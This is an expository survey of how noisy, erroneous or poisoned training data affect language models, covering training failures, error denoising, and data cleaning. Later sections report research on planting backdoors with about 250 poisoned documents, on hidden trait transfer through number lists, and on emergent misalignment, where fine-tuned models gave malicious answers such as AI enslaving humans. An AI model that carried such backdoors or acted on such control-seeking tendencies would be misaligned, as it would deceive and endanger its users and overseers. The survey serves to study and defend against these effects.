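Noise made from few distinct tokens did the most harm. In a model of 540 million parameters with 55% noise, the failure rate rose as Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise vocabulary from all 200,000 tokens to five. It hardly mattered whether they used tokens that each occur about 12 million times in the clean text or tokens that never occur there. Inserting noise between words caused more failures than overwriting words with it, although insertion leaves every original word in place.

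A high loss on the noise can't explain this. The lowest achievable loss is ln 5, or about 1.6, for five equally likely tokens and 12.2 for 200,000. The five-token noise was far easier to predict, yet it broke training more often. In the GPT-2 experiments, too, it was the narrower noise that hurt later accuracy.

One possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, is that updates accumulate in the same parameters. Each of their training steps covers about 260,000 tokens. At 55% noise, each noise token appears almost 29,000 times per step if the noise is drawn from five tokens, but less than once on average if it is drawn from the full vocabulary. The order of the tokens is random in both cases, but with only five tokens, the noise repeatedly pushes the model to predict the same ones.

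Depth affected the failure rate more than size did. Widening a ten-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters changed the rate only slightly. Deepening a model from 5 to 35 layers, which took it from 1.1 to 2.5 billion parameters, raised the rate sharply. The 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs at only 5% noise.

That last figure is 3 failed runs out of 20, compared with none out of 20 on clean text. If noise had no effect, three failures among 40 runs would all fall in the noisy half about one time in nine, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence, because more noise led to more failures at every model size, and at 70% noise all 20 runs of the 540-million-parameter model failed. Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, failed about as often as ordinary ones.

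### The largest attention logit

Too high a learning rate can also make training fail. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. Zhang and colleagues looked for a measurement that would distinguish the two causes, and found one in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. For each pair of tokens, such a layer computes a score called an attention logit:

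(query · key) / √d

The query is a list of d numbers computed from the current token, and the key is a similar list computed from the token it may draw on. The layer uses them to compute a score, called a logit, for each token it may draw on, then exponentiates the logits and scales them into weights that add up to 1. A token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. When logits run into the thousands, practically all the weight can fall on a single token, and training becomes unstable.

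Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest logit at step 1,000, around the time of the earliest failures. In the noise experiments, settings with a largest logit above about 1,800 had at least one failure in 20 runs. When they trained on clean data with learning rates that were too high, the threshold was about 4,000. The largest logit in noisy runs never reached 4,000, even at noise rates where every run failed. If a run fails, a largest logit between the two thresholds therefore suggests that noise caused the failure, while one above 4,000 suggests that the learning rate was too high.

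A second clue is that the parameters grew larger with the learning rate but not with the noise rate. The large logits came from query and key vectors that had grown too long. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled both to a standard length before multiplying them, all the failures disappeared, even at 70% noise. Their models used d = 128, so this rescaling keeps every logit below √128, or about 11, before any learned scaling. Cleaning the data still gave a better loss.

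The thresholds don't carry over to every model. In the earlier work on learning rates that Zhang and colleagues reproduced, the threshold was 10,000 at step 2,000. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fully trained model that works normally, has a largest logit of about 4,800. It attributes the large values to constants that the model adds to its queries and keys. The noise experiments left these constants out. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) traces collapsed attention to low-precision arithmetic, so a large logit may have nothing to do with noise or the learning rate.

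### Why the two studies differ

| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million, with a check at 774 million | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
| Layers | 12 in the main model | 5 to 35 |
| Noise tokens | almost the whole vocabulary | five in most experiments |
| Placement | one block after the text | scattered inside documents |
| Highest noise rate | 20% | 70% |
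| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0185, before scaling for width |
| Runs per setting | 1 | 20 |

The results don't contradict each other. Ru and colleagues used noise drawn uniformly from the full vocabulary, which was also the mildest kind that Zhang and colleagues tested. The second study's scaling method lowers the learning rate for wider models, but the rate for most weights in its 540-million-parameter model is still about 0.0046, nearly eight times the rate in the first study. A model already close to instability may need only a small disturbance to fail.

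The placement of noise also changes the theory. When noise tokens are inserted at random, they can follow any piece of text, so clean text and noise occur in the same contexts. Even a perfect model must then assign a share α of its probability to noise at every position. Its loss on the real words rises by the full −ln(1 − α), which is 0.051 at 5% noise and 0.80 at 55%. This accounts for at least part of the higher loss on clean tokens that Zhang and colleagues saw in runs that didn't fail, but it doesn't explain why other runs failed.

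Real collections contain both documents that are entirely noise and documents with noise mixed into the text. A page in the wrong character encoding is an example of the first. The change log of the Linux kernel, one of the examples in Zhang and colleagues, is an example of the second, with random-looking codes of digits and letters among its sentences. But neither study varied only the placement of the noise. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), which proposes a warm-up on artificial text as a remedy, comes closer. It corrupts whole samples in some experiments, and shuffles tokens or damages short spans in others. Its main measure is the loss on clean text, which is better evidence of gradual damage than of failed runs.

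When a training document contains a wrong token, the model has to predict that token and then use it as context for later ones. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) presents a way to study these two effects separately. It replaces some words with random tokens and others with tokens that a small model ranked 10th to 50th as continuations. The ranked tokens are wrong but plausible, so they are easier to predict than the random ones. Neither kind of replacement depends on the words that follow.

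Reports on full-scale training also link instability to text with few distinct tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) found long repeated sequences in many of the batches where the loss or the gradient norm (the size of the adjustment a batch calls for) suddenly jumped. A sequence could cause a jump in a large model but not in a small one, or stop causing one after the data was reshuffled. Leaving such sequences out of the loss removed many, but not all, of the jumps in the gradient norm. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two early spikes to stretches of text with very few distinct tokens, in some cases one token repeated 8,192 times. Its developers then dropped every sample with fewer than 82 distinct tokens.

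This resembles the five-token experiments, but unlike random noise, a token repeated thousands of times is extremely predictable, so the two may destabilise training in different ways. Most such disturbances are much less serious than a failed run. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the gradient norm exceeded its normal limit on only 0.16% of steps after the warm-up, and recovered immediately each time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes models of up to 375 billion parameters, likewise found that most spikes were brief. They were hard to predict, because the gradient norm was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike.

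### Facts that never get stored

A model can reach a good loss in training without learning some of the facts in its data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models learned from invented biographies, each giving details such as a person's birth date, university and employer. They used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits of information it had stored. Without junk data, models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times.

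They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk and trained for eight times as long, so that the model still saw each useful fact 100 times. The amount it stored fell by a factor of as much as 20, so lost exposure can't be the reason. With 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, the models stored 3, 1.5 and 1.3 times less than a junk-free model did with 100. Even the longest of these runs, 80 times the length of the original, reached only about 0.8 bits per parameter instead of 2.

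The junk in this experiment consisted of biographies of other invented people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, so that most of them appeared once or not at all. They were written exactly like the useful ones, and nothing in the text showed which facts would come up again. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead used junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. This fits the argument about contexts, since the token gives useful text a context that junk never has. The result is therefore evidence that large numbers of rare, well-formed facts, such as the serial numbers on shopping sites, can do harm, but it is little evidence about the effect of garbled pages.

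Later work showed that longer training doesn't always help. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with real web text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it had still learned almost none of them after training on each one about 3,000 times.

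Gu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model's limited capacity goes where it lowers the loss most. Ordinary web text contains a lot worth learning, so a small model uses its capacity there and has none left for facts that make up too little of the data. A larger model has capacity to spare, so it starts to learn facts when they make up a smaller share of the data. Gibberish contains almost nothing to learn and takes up very little capacity, which helps to explain why it does so much less harm. By the same reasoning, even a collection with no errors can keep a model from learning some facts.

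### Finding out which case applies

1. Look at a random sample of training sequences in the form in which the model will receive them. Note whether meaningless text fills whole documents or sits inside good ones, and count the distinct tokens in each sequence. Scattered noise and very low counts are the warning signs for instability.

2. Train two small models, one on the data as they are and one on a version without the gibberish. Compare them after equal numbers of steps, and again after equal numbers of clean tokens. If the gap in loss closes in the second comparison, the noise has mainly cost training time. Test both models on later tasks as well, because their losses may hide a difference.

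3. To test for instability, use a narrow model with as many layers as the final one, and several seeds. A shallow model may train without trouble on data that would make a deep one fail.

4. If a run does fail, restart it from an earlier checkpoint with cleaner data and the same learning rate, and separately with the same data and a lower rate. Compare the largest attention logit with that of healthy runs of the same design at the same step.

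5. If training is stable but the model doesn't know certain facts, count how often they appear and what share of the data they make up. Then raise that share in a trial run. If the model begins to recall them, other material was crowding them out, and removing gibberish alone would probably have done little. The trial should use a model close to the final size, since a small one may miss facts that a large one would learn from the same data.

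## Contradictory answers and consistent errors: which ones a model takes up

A model can separate gibberish from ordinary text because the two rarely appear in the same context. But a wrong answer usually follows the same words as the right one, so the model divides probability between them. Which answer it gives depends on how the wrong answers are distributed and how an answer is selected from the model's probabilities.

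### Choosing the likeliest answer

Suppose that the right answer to a question makes up 40% of the answers in the training data, and six different wrong answers make up 10% each. A model that samples from these frequencies is right 40% of the time, while one that always gives the most likely answer is right every time. If the other 60% are all the same wrong answer, the second model is always wrong.

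Most systems work somewhere between these two ways of answering. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Low temperatures make the most probable answer even more likely.

| Temperature | Right answers if the errors scatter | Right answers if the errors agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
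| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The improvement in the middle column comes entirely from the way the answer is drawn.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a theory of when a model can outperform the people it imitates. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied failed training runs.) They suppose that k experts answer questions and that expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y | x). If each expert is equally likely to answer any given question, the model with the lowest loss is the average of the experts:

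f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

If each answer is given a score, the expected score of a model that samples at temperature 1 is the average of the experts' expected scores. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the model can't outperform the best expert. At some low temperature it can, but only if always giving the most likely answer would also outperform that expert.

In the simplest case, a single expert knows every answer but sometimes picks at random. With ten possible answers and a random pick 90% of the time, the expert gives the right answer 19% of the time and each wrong one 9%. A model trained on this expert and run at a temperature near zero would make no mistakes. The same holds for a group of experts who each know one part of a subject and guess evenly elsewhere, because their guesses are spread across all the answers, while those who know the right answer all give it.

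### A test on chess players

Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models neither the board nor the players' ratings. They then rated each model by its results in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three different strengths.

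At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but at temperature 1 they did not surpass those players. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play sensible moves and lose through blunders that differ from player to player.

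The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 data varied less than those in the other two sets. This explanation is plausible but hardly tested, since there were only three data sets.

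The theorem also doesn't apply to much of a chess game, because it assumes that every expert answers every question, and after about 15 moves nearly every position is new. There are then no past moves to count, and the model has to carry over what it learned from similar positions. The chess result therefore gives better evidence than the theorem does for denoising on questions with few or no recorded answers.

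### When most people are wrong

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, simulated sources that each knew part of it, and trained GPT-2 on what the sources wrote. With 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

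Each source in this experiment drew its own false beliefs at random. Abreu and colleagues point out that in reality, people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still outperform its sources through what they call skill selection, if people write more about what they know.

If 10 lawyers know the answer to a legal question, 90 other people all believe the same myth, and everyone writes one page, the myth makes up 90% of the data. If instead each lawyer writes ten pages and only 30 of the others write one each, the right answer has 100 of the 130 pages. The model then gives it 77% of the probability even at temperature 1, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

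For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both in this way only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is a source's expected score on a question, g is the probability that an answer to that question in the data comes from that source, and E is the average over questions. The condition requires that, on balance, the source that scores higher on a question also supplies more of the answers to it. If the value is positive, the model scores above the average of its two sources. It scores above the better source only if the value exceeds the difference between the sources' overall scores.

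In the experiments on selection, each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model still became accurate when there were enough sources and they kept closely to their own areas. In the third route, skill generalisation, the model combines facts even though no single source knew all of them. Abreu and colleagues removed all false facts from those experiments, so they provide no evidence about errors.

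### Children and adults

People sometimes regularise inconsistent language too. In *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2009), Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport taught adults and children invented languages that used determiners (words like "the") inconsistently. Adults reproduced the inconsistency when only a few forms competed, but when one common form competed with many rare ones, they used the common form almost all the time. Rarity alone does not explain this, since adults learned rare forms well when each had its own consistent context. Children regularised almost every inconsistent pattern.

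Jenny Singleton and Newport described a natural case in *When Learners Surpass Their Models* (2004). A deaf boy called Simon learned American Sign Language only from his parents, who had learned it late and made many grammatical mistakes. At seven, he used most of the forms tested about as well as children whose parents were native signers.

The adults in the experiments behaved a little like a model whose temperature falls as the errors scatter more widely, while the children behaved like one whose temperature is always low. The comparison is limited because regularising replaces rare forms with common ones, whether or not the common ones are right. In grammar they usually are, since a community's usage largely defines correctness, but a factual claim can be common and still be false.

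### Whether training favours the truth

A model can choose the most likely answer just by learning how often each answer appears in its training data. Training might also make correct answers more probable than their frequency warrants. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this on 5,000 mathematics problems covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the data twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

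Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on each of two versions of the data. In one, the errors were random. A solution might state that 6x + 15 − 4x is 2x + 11, and the next problem would have a different kind of error. In the other, one false rule applied to every problem of a given type, so that a(b + c) always became ab + c.

Researchers usually measure such a preference by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This exaggerates the preference whenever an error can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. It gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model has given it no more than its share of the data. Krestnikov therefore compares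 the correct solution with every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors can take.

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions. A second set of problems, from a different generator, gave 59.4%. On the first set, comparing the correct solutions only with the single wrong solution in the data would have given 77.6%, and the usual count of pairs won gave 87.4%. Those measures made a preference of 9 points above 50% look like one of 28 or 37.

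With the consistent false rule, the correct solutions' share was 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability, so the shortfall from 50% does not indicate a preference for false solutions. Among problems whose solutions were equally long, the share was 49.3%.

Results from the smaller models are harder to interpret. When the errors were random, the 3.5-million-parameter model assigned only 18.6% of the probability to the correct solutions. But small models put a lot of probability on wrong solutions that never occurred in their data. On a related set of problems with no errors, a model of that size scored only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million parameters. The measure could therefore hide a small preference for correct solutions in the smallest models.

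Further experiments varied the share of errors. When each correct solution came with four random errors, the model assigned the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, well above the 20% that its frequency would predict. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the model favored the more frequent solution. It ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

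The kind of error mattered more for the answers the models wrote. When it chose the most likely next character at each step, the largest model solved 52.8% of the problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. Part of this gap may have the same cause as the improvement in chess, since a correct solution can be the most likely answer when the wrong answers differ from one another.

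### The failure of the compression explanation

Krestnikov began with an explanation based on compression. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text. A correct rule covers thousands of solutions, whereas each random error has to be stored separately. A simple false rule takes about as much space to store as the true one, so training should not favour either. The explanation also predicts that as a false rule gets more complicated, the model should assign less probability to it and more to the truth.

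One test of this prediction assigned several false rules to problems at random. The model won 47% of pairs with one rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the correct solutions' share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and only 38.7% with ten. The apparent preference for correct solutions came from dividing the wrong answers among more forms. An earlier version of the paper relied on this experiment as its main evidence, and Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim.

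The other test used a single false rule of adjustable complexity. The rule added an error to a multiplication, taking the error from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table takes more storage, so the truth's share should have risen with the table's length. In the largest model, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. When the correct solution was compared only with the wrong solution in the data, its share did appear to rise, from 55.6% to 71.8%, because a model that hasn't fully learned the table spreads its probability over the other entries.

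The one-entry table is also an exception to the finding about consistent errors. It is a single, simple false rule, yet models of every size still assigned more than half of the probability to the correct solutions. The rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the remaining steps correct, but Krestnikov doesn't know whether that explains the difference.

In a third experiment, which came closer to isolating what matters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed only how one was chosen for the training data. The table gives the results for a 474-million-parameter model.

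| How the data picked the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which the model never learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The model favored the correct answer more when it couldn't predict the error from the problem. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random errors and errors determined by one digit. A fixed rule that is too hard for the model to learn therefore has the same effect as random error. Whether an error counts as consistent depends partly on the model, and a larger model may find a pattern that a smaller one misses.

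The correct answer still held 65.1% against the particular wrong answer in the data, so the 43.4% doesn't show that the model came to favour that wrong answer. The rest of the false probability lay on other wrong answers, which could mean that the model was less sure of its arithmetic. The two sets of data also contained different problems. All of this evidence comes from mathematics with a known list of possible errors, whereas natural text allows too many false alternatives for their probabilities to be summed. One result did carry over to natural text. When Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan", models showed no preference for the true version.

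### Errors that nothing contradicts

The false solutions in these experiments competed with correct ones. A model can be much more likely to learn a rare error when no correct answers compete with it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that linked an unusual phrase, called a trigger, to the harmless but easily measured behaviour of producing gibberish. The hidden link between the trigger and the behaviour is called a backdoor.

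Researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Models of every size learned the link from 250 planted documents, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's, so their share fell more than twentyfold with little change in the effect.

This is compatible with the contamination formula, even though a smaller α means less damage there, because α is an average over the whole collection. Nearly all texts that contain the trigger show the planted behaviour, however much other text there is. As with gibberish in separate documents, the context distinguishes these texts from the rest, so more clean data doesn't contradict them. The model needs only enough examples to learn the link between trigger and behaviour.

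The same reasoning may apply to some accidental errors. Hardly any correct text contains the words that led GPT-3 to produce "vegetative electron microscopy", so the mistake had little correct text to compete with. By contrast, a wrong date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge competes with every page that gives the right one.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of planted examples in two other settings. In one, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with documents that made it switch from English to German. In the other, they planted examples in fine-tuning data, the much smaller sets used to adapt a model after pretraining. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the effect of the planted ones.

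Their results cover only simple behaviours, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that produce a finished assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found that planted behaviour can survive later training on clean data and that it grew stronger with model size.

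General damage to a model follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how random corruption affected models' predictions of clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share:

damage ≈ C × α^a

The exponent a and the constant C changed with model size and training time. The share of corrupted text matters here because the corruption affects the model's predictions in general. If a collection is 99.99% clean, a developer therefore has good reason to expect a low loss on clean text, but can't conclude that the model has learned nothing false from the other 0.01%.

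### When clean data make an error stronger

Adding clean data can make a planted pattern more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. The training data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all marked with a white patch and labelled as 7, along with correctly labelled, unpatched images of the other digits. When they tested the network on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, it classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

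In the bad examples alone, either the patch or the digits themselves could explain the label 7. Adding clean images of the same digits ruled out the digits, leaving the patch as the only explanation.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression that penalises large weights. Suppose, for example, that every bad example has a task feature of strength 3 and a trigger feature of strength 1, and that the regression has to predict 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, so the trigger alone produces only 0.1. Clean examples contain the task feature without the trigger and have to give 0, so they push the task's weight to zero and the trigger's weight must rise to 1.

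The researchers found the same effect in language models. They instructed a model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone didn't make the copy answer in German.

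No list contained a German word, so nobody could have found the error by reading the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* similarly reports that number lists from a model with harmful tendencies passed those tendencies on, even without numbers such as 666. These experiments used text from a model closely related to the learner, and Clarke and colleagues note that this kind of hidden transfer requires the two models to share a starting point. The digit experiment did not depend on a shared starting point.

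Clean data sometimes strengthen a pattern learned from bad examples. This effect was greatest when the clean examples closely resembled the bad ones apart from the trigger, and it required a minimum number of bad examples. Still, a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch will be harmless in a larger collection.

### Narrow wrong answers with broad effects

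Some errors change a model's behaviour on subjects the bad data doesn't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

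The fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The flawed code therefore had this effect only in a context where an honest, competent assistant would not have produced it.

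Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on wrong advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers led to broad misbehaviour, and no set of correct answers did. Subtle errors were slightly more harmful than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect, even though the model was shown no examples of them.

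Six thousand pieces of bad advice may have no factual error in common, but the same kind of author could have written them all. Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Shifting towards a malicious character makes all the bad answers more probable at once, which lowers the loss, but it also changes how the model answers other questions.

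They tested this by breaking the model's internal activity into features people can interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

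*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the effect. This fits the explanation, because examples from more varied subjects have less in common apart from their supposed author.

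Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers in a set of 6,000. Mild misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The internal feature became more active at 5%, before they detected any change in behaviour with their questions. The misbehaviour was easy to reverse in their tests. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

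### How far to trust the finding

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The 20% that Betley and colleagues reported for GPT-4o came from eight selected questions, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers.

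A more serious objection is that the data may not have to be wrong to produce misalignment. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. After training on odd aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on a taste for toilet humour. An earlier study had reported 4.01% for malicious code. Either a model can take on a bad character without any bad examples, or the usual scoring method counts some odd answers as malicious. Either way, a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that errors in the data were responsible.

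*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and describes the effect as brittle. It attributes part of the measured change to features of the data sets and the tests, and recommends controlling for response length. This is good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it doesn't easily explain why flawed code stopped having the effect when the user had asked for flawed code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such wide effects. It also distinguishes the results by type of data: insecure code tends to lead to control-seeking and privacy violations, and wrong advice to harmful recommendations.

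Nearly all of the training sets in these experiments came from language models that were told to be wrong. People's accidental errors may have much less in common. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, they saw broad misbehaviour only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Ordinary mistakes in web text are therefore unlikely to cause broad misbehaviour. A few thousand fine-tuning examples from one careless supplier or one faulty model are a more realistic danger.

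## Finding and removing errors before training

Developers cleaning a collection usually start by reading a sample of it. They then remove duplicates, apply simple rules, score the remaining text, repair what is worth repairing and check what they have lost. The steps that need the least computation come first, so that the more demanding ones have less text to process. The order of the early steps varies. *Olmo 3*, for example, applied its first rules before searching for duplicates.

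### Auditing a sample

An audit begins with documents drawn at random, which people judge against written criteria. If a share q of n documents is bad, an approximate 95% interval for the noise rate is

q ± 1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n)

If 40 documents in a sample of 400 are bad, the estimated rate for the whole collection is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 12.9%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many documents. Semnani and colleagues confirmed 23 contradictions among 700 Wikipedia facts, which by the same formula gives an interval of 2.0% to 4.6% for the rate of contradictions in Wikipedia.

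The formula fails if the sample contains no bad documents. The upper limit on their share is then about 3/n, or 0.75% for a sample of 400, which is 7.5 million bad documents in a billion. An audit of this size would almost certainly miss the 250 planted documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The interval also assumes that the auditors are always right. If they recognise only 60% of bad documents and raise no false alarms, an observed rate of 10% means a true rate of 16.7%. Auditors spot gibberish at once but have to look up a date to find out it is wrong, so it makes sense to check a smaller number of claims against outside sources and report the error rate for those claims separately. Rare subjects need their own samples, because a subject that makes up 1% of the collection will supply only about four of the 400 documents.

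An annotated sample is useful again later, for testing automatic quality classifiers. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic language model, used one for this purpose.

### What a filter costs

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are bad, and a filter removes 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. This leaves 810 good documents and 10 bad ones. The noise rate falls from 10% to 1.2%, but half of the 180 removed documents were good.

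| | Good documents left | Bad documents left | Noise rate afterwards | Good documents lost per bad one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subject | 810 | 10 | 1.2% | 1 |
| Rare subject, where the filter discards 40% of good documents | 540 | 10 | 1.8% | 4 |
| Cleaner collection, with 10 bad documents in 1,000 | 891 | 1 | 0.1% | 11 |

A filter can easily discard a larger share of the good documents on a rare subject than on others, because their vocabulary and format look unusual. If the subject makes up 1% of all good documents and loses 40% of them while everything else loses 10%, its share drops to 0.67%. This would hardly show in the overall noise rate. The loss may matter a great deal, since Gu and colleagues found that a small model learned almost nothing about facts that made up less than a certain share of its data.

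The last row is a reason to estimate the noise rate before filtering. The same filter that seems reasonable on a dirty collection discards eleven good documents for every bad one when the collection is clean.

The bad documents that pass are the ones that look most like good documents, so they may well have more in common with each other than the original hundred did.

### Duplicates

To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Finding near-copies requires measuring how much documents overlap. The usual method, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, applies many different scrambling functions to them, and keeps only the smallest result from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals the number of runs they share divided by the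 number of distinct runs in both. Two pages that share 80 of 100 distinct runs will have the same smallest result for about 80% of the functions, so the program can estimate the overlap without comparing the full texts.

Deduplication is one of the few cleaning steps that weaken consistent errors. If 60 copies of one page give the wrong year for the Sydney Harbour Bridge and 40 independently written pages give the right one, deduplication leaves 1 wrong page against 40 right ones. It does not remove errors that recur in otherwise different texts, such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

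Thorough deduplication can also discard useful information. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on samples from DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered web collection that still contains many copies. A simple random sample gave an average score of 44.4 across 22 tasks. Removing all near-copies before sampling lowered the score to 41.7, apparently because texts with many copies tend to be better and a simple random sample is more likely to include them. Keeping only texts with at least seven copies, and one copy of each, gave 45.8, even though this discarded more than 96% of the documents. But a sample that kept every copy of each text it included gave only 34.1.

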